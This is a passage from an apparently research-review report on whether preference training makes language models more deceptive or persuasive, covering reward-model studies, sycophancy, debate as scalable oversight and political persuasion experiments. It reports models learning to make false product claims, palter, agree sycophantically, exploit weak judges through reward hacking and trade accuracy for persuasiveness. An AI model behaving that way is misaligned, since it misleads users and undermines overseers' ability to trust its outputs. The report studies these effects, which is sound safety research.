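Wen and colleagues replied to these criticisms in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long document. In earlier debate experiments on the same reading task, the judges couldn't see the full story either. They add that they never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive people, so a flawed reward doesn't make the deception intentional. As for the shortened stories, they say that popular training software often cuts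 inputs, and that the leading companies can probably afford to train on long texts but many others can't.

The argument about hurried raters is partly right. The study's evaluators had three minutes for a passage that takes about fifteen to read, and paid raters elsewhere also work quickly. But the reward model in this study was an extreme case of a rater who can't check, because it couldn't look up any quotations, and even a hurried person can look up one that seems suspicious. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier debate experiments had help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

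The defence of shortening the stories is weaker. Raters' lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model. Hiding it makes it nearly impossible for the model to succeed honestly, which changes what training can reward. As the reply suggests, a developer may well do this by accident, but one who noticed would fix it.

The reply also describes the work as a "model organism" study, meaning one that builds a model with a known problem to examine it. This description fits the experiment well but is more modest than the one in the paper, which contrasts its standard pipeline with earlier work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked".

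### How far this applies to ordinary training

In the reading experiment, both the language model and the reward model lacked the facts. A later experiment suggests that trouble arises even when only the reward model lacks them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise customers who were choosing between products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the customer had to rely on what the chatbot said. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and judged the service before finding out whether the purchase was any good.

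As training against these judgments went on, customers' satisfaction rose and the value they got from their purchases fell. Buying a product without the required feature scored -1, buying a suitable one scored up to 1 depending on its price, and buying nothing scored 0. The average for Llama 2 7B ended below zero, so many customers must have bought products that didn't meet their needs. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot claimed that two of the options had it, although none did. The chatbot had the correct information in its input, so missing information can't explain the false claim.

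When the simulated customers instead gave feedback after learning how the purchase had turned out, both the value of their purchases and their satisfaction rose. In an online user study by Liang and colleagues, people also got better results from chatbots trained with this delayed feedback and were more satisfied with them. The study supports delayed feedback as a remedy, but it is less useful for measuring how much ordinary RLHF makes false claims more convincing, because the evidence for the decline during training comes from simulated customers.

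Evidence from simulated raters is still useful, because tricks that work on models can also work on people. In another part of their study, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write wrong maths solutions that a smaller model would accept as correct. As training continued, people with limited time also became worse at judging these solutions, which the researchers hadn't expected. Because they rewarded deception on purpose, the experiment shows that a model can learn to fool people by learning to fool a smaller model, but it doesn't show how often ordinary preference training has this effect.

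Together, these results are good evidence that training raises the false positive rate when raters, or the reward model in their place, can't check whether answers are right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment provides much evidence about standard RLHF, which uses the judgments of hired annotators.

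Ordinary preference training falls somewhere between the original reading experiment and the corrected one. A reward model normally receives the whole prompt, including any document the user supplied, so it can detect some false claims about the text. When a question depends on outside knowledge, expert skill or a future outcome, the model often can't detect a wrong answer, and neither can a hurried annotator. The effect should therefore vary with how easy the answers are to check, and the rises of 18 to 24 points are poor estimates for a typical chatbot. No later study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with a reward model that was given the stories, so the size of the effect under ordinary training is still unknown.

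## When does training for approval also improve correctness?

In the previous section, wrong answers became more convincing mainly when the raters, or the reward model used in their place, couldn't check them. That leaves two opposing claims about preference training in general. One is that training for approval rewards rhetoric regardless of the facts, so models learn to sound right. The other is that true answers are easier to defend because the evidence supports them, so a model that learns to win approval also becomes more accurate.

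The reweighting formula implies that training multiplies the odds of a right answer by the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's right answers divided by the average among its wrong ones. Accuracy improves if this ratio is above 1. If raters respond only to rhetoric, and right and wrong answers are equally well written, the ratio is 1 and accuracy stays the same. The ratio can fall below 1, lowering accuracy, when people would rather hear the wrong answer.

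### When the wrong answer is better news

Customers like to hear that the cheapest product does what they want, so shopping advice is a good place to look for ratios below 1. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the shopping chatbots from *RLHS*, which learned from simulated customers who rated the advice before finding out whether the product suited them. The paper calls the checkpoint from before this training a "base LLM", but it answers customers like any chatbot, so it is what this report calls a starting model.

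In each scenario, the researchers took the cheapest of three products and varied the chatbot's private notes on the feature the customer wanted. A language model then read the chatbot's reply and recorded whether it claimed that the product had the feature. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| What the notes said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF | Odds multiplied by |
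|---|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | 6 |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 21 |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 16 |

The multiplier is smallest in the first row, where it should be largest if true claims had earned extra reward. This is a rough test, because each row averages over many prompts. Before RLHF, the notes confirmed 73% of the chatbot's claims that a product had the feature, compared with 39% after RLHF. The three kinds of scenario were equally common, so if the chatbot had always claimed that the product had the feature, the notes would have confirmed 33% of its claims.

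The paper's title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Liars have to keep track of the truth to avoid it, and bullshitters don't. To measure this indifference, Liang and colleagues compared the chatbot's claims with its answers when they asked it directly whether a product had the feature:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

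Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked directly, $y$ is 1 if it told the customer yes and 0 if it told them no, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$. Suppose a model's probabilities of "yes" for four products are 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it tells customers yes, yes, no and no, the index is 0.01. If it tells them yes, no, yes and no, the index is 0.86. A model that consistently lies, saying no, no, yes and yes, also gets 0.01, so a low index doesn't mean that a model is honest.

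RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them, though they acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture its uncertainty.

Another language model, o3-mini, also checked the replies for four kinds of misleading language. In the shopping test, empty rhetoric (fluent text without substance) rose by 39.8% after RLHF, unverified claims by 55.6%, and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 57.8%. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the chatbot correctly recommends one for $302. Afterwards, it recommends one for $268 that "may meet your requirement", although its notes contain no information about that model's filter.

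The "may" in that reply is a hedge, and such vague wording rose by 26.8%. Preference training can therefore increase hedging when it helps make the sale, even though the raters in earlier sections mostly disliked hedging.

Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, seems to have hurt customers more than empty rhetoric did. In a regression on the value of customers' purchases, which ran from -1 to 1, paltering lowered the value by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after it. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after RLHF. The increases were much smaller outside the shop, between 4% and 10% on political questions and on a set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant.

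The counts of misleading language depend on a judge that is hard to check. When 1,200 people labelled a sample of 30 scenarios, they barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge matched the majority in 70–90% of cases. But participants saw only the conversation, so they often couldn't tell whether a true statement was paltering, which depends on what the assistant left out. In a second study, people agreed with the judge about 90% of the time, but they had read its reasoning first. The table of product claims is more reliable because the judge only had to work out what the chatbot had said about one feature.

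### Choosing between a true answer and a convincing one

The simulated customers had nothing to compare the chatbot's claims with. In an experiment from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, raters saw a true and a false answer side by side. Both answers responded to a prompt in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The false answers agreed with the user. To make them convincing, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a preference model (or reward model) scored highest. Some of the true answers only corrected the user, while others also explained the mistake.

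The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the false answer to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction to the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it picked the false one 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. Correct answers therefore had an advantage, but only when they came with an explanation. The test was also biased towards the false answers, since only they had been through best-of-4,096 selection.

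To test how far that advantage goes, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. This made the answers more truthful overall, but on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still agreed with the user. A judge that always picked a truthful answer when one was available would have reduced this to about 25%.

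During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave increasingly biased feedback on work that users said they liked or disliked, and it more often went along with users who named the wrong author of a poem. Best-of-N selection with the same preference model had reduced agreement with these wrong attributions. The starting models and prompts were different, so the same preference model can increase a habit in one setting and reduce it in another.

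In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined whether models keep answers they have good reason to trust. When a user objected and named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Firmly held answers are presumably right more often, so a model that tracked correctness should give them up less often. Every post-trained checkpoint sometimes gave in to objections, including those with only instruction tuning, so preference training can't be the only cause.

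Preference data can also reward tone almost exclusively. In the student project *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Ferreira (2025) had a language model write new preferred answers in an authoritative or a persuasive tone. They then used DPO to train an instruction-tuned model with half a billion parameters on each set. Averaged over several benchmarks, the original model was more accurate than 78% of the other models in the comparison, the persuasive version 68%, and the authoritative version only 30%. This is weak evidence, because the model was very small and the researchers stopped these runs after 100 steps to avoid degenerate text.

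### One adviser or two opponents

The best evidence that truth is easier to defend comes from debates between models, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this on QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't, but a tool marked quotations as verified when they matched the text. For comparison, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

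| Judge's accuracy | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These figures are for arguments chosen by best-of-16 selection, using a preference model that wasn't given the story or the right answer. When Khan and colleagues varied the strength of this selection, language model judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive advisers. People judged only the best-of-16 arguments, so the study doesn't show whether human accuracy follows the same trends.

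Part of the difference is arithmetic. Let $A_{\text{right}}$ be the share of right advice that the judge accepts and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the share of wrong advice, which is the false positive rate. If half the advice is wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy with one adviser} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}}}{2}$$

The judge's accuracy depends on the gap between how often it accepts right advice and how often it accepts wrong advice. If an adviser becomes equally more persuasive in both cases, accuracy doesn't change, and once the judge accepts nearly everything, the gap has to be small. If half the advice is right and a judge accepts 90% of all advice, it can be right at most 60% of the time, by accepting all the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point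 out that the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment agreed with the strongest advisers more than 90% of the time. Its accuracy with those advisers therefore couldn't have been much better than chance, whatever they argued.

In a debate, persuasiveness that both sides share cancels out. Khan and colleagues rated the debaters with Elo scores, the system used in chess, and gave each model one rating for arguing right answers ($E_{\text{right}}$) and another for arguing wrong ones ($E_{\text{wrong}}$). When two copies of the model meet, the formula predicts

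$$\text{accuracy with two debaters} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_{\text{right}} - E_{\text{wrong}})/400}}$$

A 100-point advantage for the debater arguing for the correct answer gives an accuracy of 64%, and a 200-point advantage gives 76%. This advantage grew as the debaters improved, because the models got better at arguing for both answers but improved more when arguing for the correct one.

With a single adviser, selection helped wrong advice more than right advice. Khan and colleagues suggest that after RLHF, chat models already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, which leaves more room to improve the wrong ones. But that extra room should also have helped the wrong side in the debates, so having an opponent must make some difference, perhaps because a weak case looks worse next to a strong one.

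### Training the advocates

Khan and colleagues selected arguments without training a model. Arnesen and colleagues trained an instruction-following Llama 3 8B on debate transcripts, then used a version of DPO to train it to win debates, again on QuALITY questions with a judge that could see only quotations. Each preference pair contained two speeches defending the same answer, so the training rewarded arguing better rather than switching to the correct answer.

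The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Without that fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the adviser 72% of the time even before the adviser was trained, so it would have been too easy to persuade.

Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the reward did not depend on the right answer. Training the adviser with DPO did not raise accuracy, but the judge sided with the adviser about 50% of the time afterwards, up from 36%. The formula above gives a rough estimate of the effect on wrong answers, assuming accuracy stayed at 68%, its average over the adviser's checkpoints. The judge would have gone from accepting about 54% of right advice to 68%, and from about 18% of wrong advice to 32%, a 14-point rise in the false positive rate.

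In debates, the judge seems to have benefited more from comparing the evidence than from reading rebuttals. When the researchers ran the adviser once for each answer and averaged the judge's two verdicts, accuracy was 72%. It rose to 75% when the judge saw both sets of speeches together, and to 77% in real debates. Hearing a case for each answer therefore accounted for 7 of the 9 points between one adviser and a debate, even though neither adviser had seen the other's speech. Debates with a single round of speeches, where nobody could reply, were also as accurate as debates with two.

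Training against an opponent also changed what the models wrote. After DPO, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The adviser quoted 70% fewer, a barely significant drop, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge did (a correlation of 0.98), but for the advisers the correlation was only 0.51. Some of what the adviser learned therefore worked mainly on the judge used in its training. No people judged these speeches, so we don't know how many people the adviser would have fooled.

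### What the judge can check

Verified quotations account for some of the success of debate. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, judges became less accurate with both debaters and advisers. When they removed the arguments instead, judges were more accurate than with arguments and quotations together, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right, much like the fabricated evidence in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

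The single advisers had the same quotation tool, but judges still became less accurate as those advisers became more persuasive. A real quotation can be misleading if nobody supplies the one that contradicts it. Khan and colleagues found that when people got the answer wrong with a single adviser, it was usually because the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer and they failed to get the key quotations from it. In debates, people usually got the answer wrong because the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

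An opponent may help even without a hidden text or checked quotations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies in front of non-expert judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser, accuracy didn't change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). However, the debate group started lower and had more room to improve, and 57.6% is modest for a choice between two claims.

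With language models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. When similar models discussed a debate as a panel, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than the only judge with a wrong answer adopted the right one. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong positions may be more persuasive under equal conditions, but the pattern reversed in diverse panels. Since the researchers didn't train the debaters or select their arguments for persuasiveness, the experiment can't show how more persuasive arguments would have affected the judges.

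In all these debates, accuracy means the judge's accuracy. A more accurate judge should be a better source of reward, but a model trained on its verdicts may not give more correct answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether it does, using competition-style maths problems. They trained an instruction-tuned Gemini model to convince a smaller, weaker judge model that its solutions were right. The judge read each solution in full but never saw the reference answer. In a second setup, a copy of the model being trained wrote a critique of each solution for the judge to read, and earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

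| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the reference answer | 77.3% |

The model started at just under 67%, so training for the approval of a weaker judge improved its accuracy by about 6 points even without a critic. After the peak, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy held up for much longer. This delay matters more than the extra 2 points at the peak, since a developer with no reference answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

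A critic trained for approval can mislead the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the judge sided with the critic on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which made some valid objections hard to explain. They think debate training without such restrictions will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

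A critic may also help less as the gap in ability between supervisor and model widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four games for supervising AI systems. Debate did best for a given gap, but success rates in all four games fell as the model got stronger.

Ordinary preference training has features of both setups. Labelers usually compare several answers to the same prompt, as they did for InstructGPT, and when those answers disagree, the labelers are much like a judge who reads two advisers together. But the reward model then scores each answer by itself, so during training the language model is more like a single adviser, with nobody to point out what it left out. Unlike advisers assigned an answer, it can switch to the right one if that scores higher, so accuracy can improve as it did in the maths experiment.

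## Do preference-optimized models change opinions more?

The experiments so far mostly used questions with right answers. Political opinions usually can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers measure how much people's agreement with a statement changes after they read a text or talk to a chatbot.

By this measure, selecting a chatbot's replies for persuasiveness makes it change people's opinions more. The evidence that training for ordinary approval has the same effect is much weaker.

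### Approval and persuasion are different rewards

Rewarding a model for answers that raters like is different from rewarding it for answers that change people's opinions. Suppose a user mentions that they want the US to keep the penny and asks what the model thinks. The user will probably prefer an answer that agrees, but that answer can't change their opinion much. An answer that argues for abolishing the penny may annoy the user and still shift their view.

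If the trait is the shift in opinion, the covariance formula from the section on approval covers both cases. Training for approval increases the average shift only if the answers raters like also tend to move people more. If the reward is the shift itself, the ideal trained model moves opinions more than the starting model, as long as the starting model's answers differ in how persuasive they are.

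As an example with invented numbers, suppose 30% of a model's answers on an issue argue hard for one side and shift readers' opinions by 8 points, while the rest are balanced and shift them by 2. The average shift is 3.8 points. If raters prefer the balanced answer 60% of the time, training for approval at $\beta = 1$ reduces the share of one-sided answers to 22% and the average shift to 3.3 points. If training instead gives one-sided answers an extra unit of reward for moving opinions, their share rises to 54% and the average shift to 5.2 points.

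The two rewards are closer when the user asks for a persuasive text, because raters will presumably prefer more persuasive texts. In all the experiments below, researchers told the models to persuade.

### Choosing replies that change minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which UK adults discussed politics with a chatbot. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues and had 76,977 participants, counting some people more than once. In a later manuscript of the paper, the researchers reported 42,357 separate individuals.

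Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. The chatbot then argued for that position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Participants rated their agreement again after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

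The second experiment tested two ways of making Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning on 9,270 especially persuasive conversations from the first experiment, so that the model would imitate them.

The other method used a reward model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers call this "persuasion post-training", but it is best-of-N selection, which leaves the Llama model's weights unchanged. They also tried using the reward model to select from the fine-tuned models' replies.

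The paper's figures compare these versions with one labeled "Base", which had also been trained further after pretraining. For the Llama models, "Base" is a chat model that the researchers made by fine-tuning the pretrained model on 100,000 ordinary conversations. For commercial models such as GPT-4o, it is the finished product, including whatever preference training the developer had already done. No participant talked to a model that had only been pretrained. The study therefore measures how much persuasion training adds to a chat model, and it can't show how much more persuasive a pretrained model becomes when it is turned into a chat model.

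The table shows the main results, including a comparison of two releases of GPT-4o. All changes are in percentage points.

| What changed | Effect on opinions | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama imitates persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Reward model picks Llama's replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Prompt asks for facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
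| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report in their abstract that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 51% is a maximum and the 27% is an average across the experiments. On average, the best prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points and a basic prompt by 8.3. The 51% presumably refers to the small Llama model, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. Across both Llama models, the reward model added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3, a 32% increase and the same gain in points as the best prompt achieved over the basic one.

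### Why selection helped commercial models less

Commercial models moved opinions by 9.8 points without the reward model, which added only 0.6 points. The reward model did not change their effect in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third, where it chose from 20 candidates instead of 12.

A simple formula shows what could explain this. If the candidates' effects on opinion follow a bell curve, and so do the reward model's scores, the expected gain from picking one reply is

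$$\text{gain} = c_N \, \rho \, \sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' effects, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and those effects. The constant $c_N$ grows with the number of candidates, from 1.63 for 12 to 1.87 for 20. More candidates should have increased the gain, so $\rho$ or $\sigma$ was probably lower for the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that $\sigma$ was lower, because developers' training may make replies more consistent. As with assertive style, a reward has little effect if the answers hardly differ in the trait it favours.

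### Model size against training

Larger models were more persuasive too. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in pretraining computation was associated with 1.6 points more opinion change (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). The cleanest estimate, 1.8 points, comes from the models that the researchers gave identical chat training. Among commercial models, the estimate was 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9). Either size matters less for those models, or differences in their training hide its effect.

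Persuasion training can make up for a large difference in size. With the reward model picking its replies, the small Llama model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is thought to have used about 50 times as much computing power in pretraining. The researchers predict that using a hundred times more computing power than the largest models of the time would add 3.2 points of persuasiveness, slightly less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size.

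### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in each conversation and had a language model with web search rate their accuracy. Its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. Most claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the conversations where the researchers expected the combination of model, prompt, personalization and training to have the most effect, opinions moved by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

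False claims don't seem to be more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it did not become more persuasive. The number of claims a model makes does seem to matter. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence produced the most claims and the largest shift in opinions, and when the newer GPT-4o made more claims, more of them were wrong.

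The number of claims explains little of the reward model's success. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The reward model added about 1.15 claims per conversation, which would predict a gain of only 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.3. The reward model may also have picked more relevant claims or better wording, or the 0.3 figure may not apply outside the comparison of prompts.

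Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, made claims more accurate but did not significantly increase persuasion. Perhaps this is because some of the conversations the Llama models imitated came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Training the weights directly on persuasion can also reduce accuracy. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports more fabricated claims after reinforcement learning that rewarded changing a simulated listener's beliefs.

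### Persuasion training one stage at a time

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured how much texts from checkpoints at three training stages changed readers' opinions. The researchers randomly assigned 835 people in the US to read texts from one of the checkpoints, texts from GPT-4, or neutral sentences. Each person read about 10 political questions and marked their opinion on a continuous scale before and after each text. All the models tailored their texts to the reader's age, politics, values and other details.

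Dalmiere and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that another developer had altered to refuse fewer requests. This was not a base model, since Meta had already given the Instruct model instruction tuning and preference training. The altered model still refused some requests to make a text more persuasive, so they first fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which made it comply.

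The next step was supervised fine-tuning on arguments from an Anthropic dataset, which records a reader's agreement with the claim before and after reading each argument. For the preference stage, the researchers paired arguments for the same claim if one had shifted its reader's agreement by over two points more than the other. They labeled the argument that changed its reader's opinion more as "preferred", regardless of whether anyone liked it.

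They trained on these pairs with identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO. DPO keeps pushing the preferred and rejected answers apart, while IPO aims for a fixed gap. For each pair, it minimizes

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $y_w$ is the more persuasive argument, $y_l$ is the less persuasive one, and $\pi_0$ is the checkpoint before this stage. At $\tau = 0.5$, the target is for training to multiply the odds of the more persuasive argument against the other by 2.72. A smaller $\tau$ means a stronger push.

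These were the results:

| What people read | Readers | Mean change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| Model after conspiracy fine-tuning | 164 | 0.103 |
| Model after persuasive fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 |
| Model after preference optimization | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. Preference optimization added only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

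### How much the null result rules out

Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that a result this close to zero doesn't prove the preference stage had no effect. The means in the table and the spreads they report give a 95% interval of roughly −0.046 to 0.059 for that effect. The preference stage could therefore have made the model less persuasive, or it could have added more than three quarters of the 0.076 that persuasive fine-tuning added.

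Both stages also used the same data. After ten passes over the arguments, the model may have had little left to learn from comparisons showing which ones worked best. A new set might have helped more.

The preference training may also have been too weak. The researchers tried three values of $\tau$, from 0.15, where the training target multiplies the odds by 28, to 0.85, where it multiplies them by 1.8. They chose among the settings with an automatic judge that checked only whether the output was coherent, so the chosen setting may not have been the most persuasive. They don't report how much this stage changed the texts.

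GPT-4's texts changed readers' opinions no more than a neutral sentence did, even though GPT-4 had instructions to persuade and the same personal details as the other models. The neutral sentences weren't entirely neutral, since each stated the position, as in "The penny should stay in circulation." Even so, the result is surprising, because in the UK experiments a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points compared with a control group. Something about the American test or its prompts may have hidden GPT-4's usual effect.

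The analysis also has problems. The researchers didn't preregister the study, which they describe as an oversight, though they say they had settled the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The data also violated assumptions of their planned statistical test, because the effect of training depended on readers' initial opinions. They added an analysis to allow for this, but its results don't fit the rest of the paper. In the added analysis, the preference-optimized model is 0.121 below the fine-tuned one for readers with a middling initial opinion, while in the paper's adjusted averages it is 0.007 above for readers with an average initial opinion.

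### Why both studies can be right

The two studies seem to contradict each other. Imitation had almost no effect on how persuasive Hackenburg and colleagues' Llama models were, but a reward for persuasion made them more persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues' model became more persuasive through imitation, and training it on preferences based on persuasion added almost nothing.

The reward model result may not conflict with Dalmiere and colleagues' result. Their fine-tuned model moved opinions by 0.122 compared with the neutral sentences. If preference optimization had increased this by 32%, as the reward model did for the Llama models, the gain would have been 0.039. That is well inside the interval of −0.046 to 0.059, so a study of this size could easily have missed it.

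The methods also differed greatly. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations. At each turn, it picked the best of a dozen replies to what the participant had just written. In Dalmiere and colleagues' preference stage, any improvement had to come from changing the model's weights, using a dataset the model had already been trained on. Their readers got one text on each question and couldn't reply to it.

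Imitation probably gave different results because the models had different abilities beforehand. The Llama models in the UK experiments could already hold a persuasive conversation, and the examples they imitated came from chatbots doing the same task. Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so it had much more room to improve. Training it on ordinary arguments probably taught it to make a proper case for a given claim. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that supervised fine-tuning is generally a better way to make a chatbot persuasive.

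### What about ordinary post-training?

Neither experiment in persuasion training used a reward for general approval, but a small pilot study in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. The researchers made three chat versions of Llama 2 7B by fine-tuning the base model on 10,000 examples from each of three public datasets. They compared these models' messages with those from Meta's own chat version, which had also been through RLHF. With 2,325 participants, they found no significant difference in how far the messages moved opinions.

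If RLHF made a model much better at changing opinions, Meta's version should have had an advantage. But the pilot used only 30 messages per model, so it could have missed a modest one. Meta's instruction tuning also used different data, so RLHF wasn't the only difference. The public datasets consist largely of answers from OpenAI's chat models, so a model tuned on them may have learned a style shaped by preference training.

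A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o suggests the opposite. The researchers attribute the newer version's 3.5-point advantage to OpenAI's post-training, which suggests that a developer can make a chatbot considerably more persuasive through a routine update. But OpenAI's methods are not public, so the difference could come from preference training, new instruction-tuning examples, or some other change.

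More recent models are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people who had strong incentives to win. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions. The models' effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at a follow-up 5 to 10 months later.

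This study tested only finished models and, in the experiments on opinions, prompted all of them to provide information. It didn't compare them with earlier checkpoints, so their advantage over people can't be attributed to preference training.

The models normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Length and speed changed together, so their separate effects are unknown, but the result shows that a model's persuasiveness can change a lot without any change in training.

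The study also offers evidence on which habits from earlier sections might change opinions. The models used fewer boosters and fewer hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' advantage, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from sounding certain. Length is a more likely explanation, since a longer reply has room for more claims. But the number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of words did, so padding probably wouldn't help much. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

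## Does preference training create rhetorical habits or bring out those learned in pretraining?

Pretraining text includes sales copy, newspaper editorials and forum arguments, so a base model has already learned to predict persuasive writing. Preference training might only make a model use those styles more often (elicitation), or it might teach habits the model didn't learn in pretraining. Most of the evidence supports elicitation, at least for simple habits of wording. But many studies compare base models with finished chat models, which mixes the effects of preference training with those of instruction tuning.

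### What each hypothesis predicts

If preference training only brings a habit out, the base model should already show it now and then. If preference training creates the habit, the base model shouldn't be able to produce it. Researchers can check in three ways:

| Test on the base model | If training brings the habit out | If training creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample many answers | A few show the habit | None do |
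| Put example answers in the prompt | The model picks up the habit | Examples have little effect |
| Add a vector to its internal activations | Some vector makes the habit more common | No vector does |

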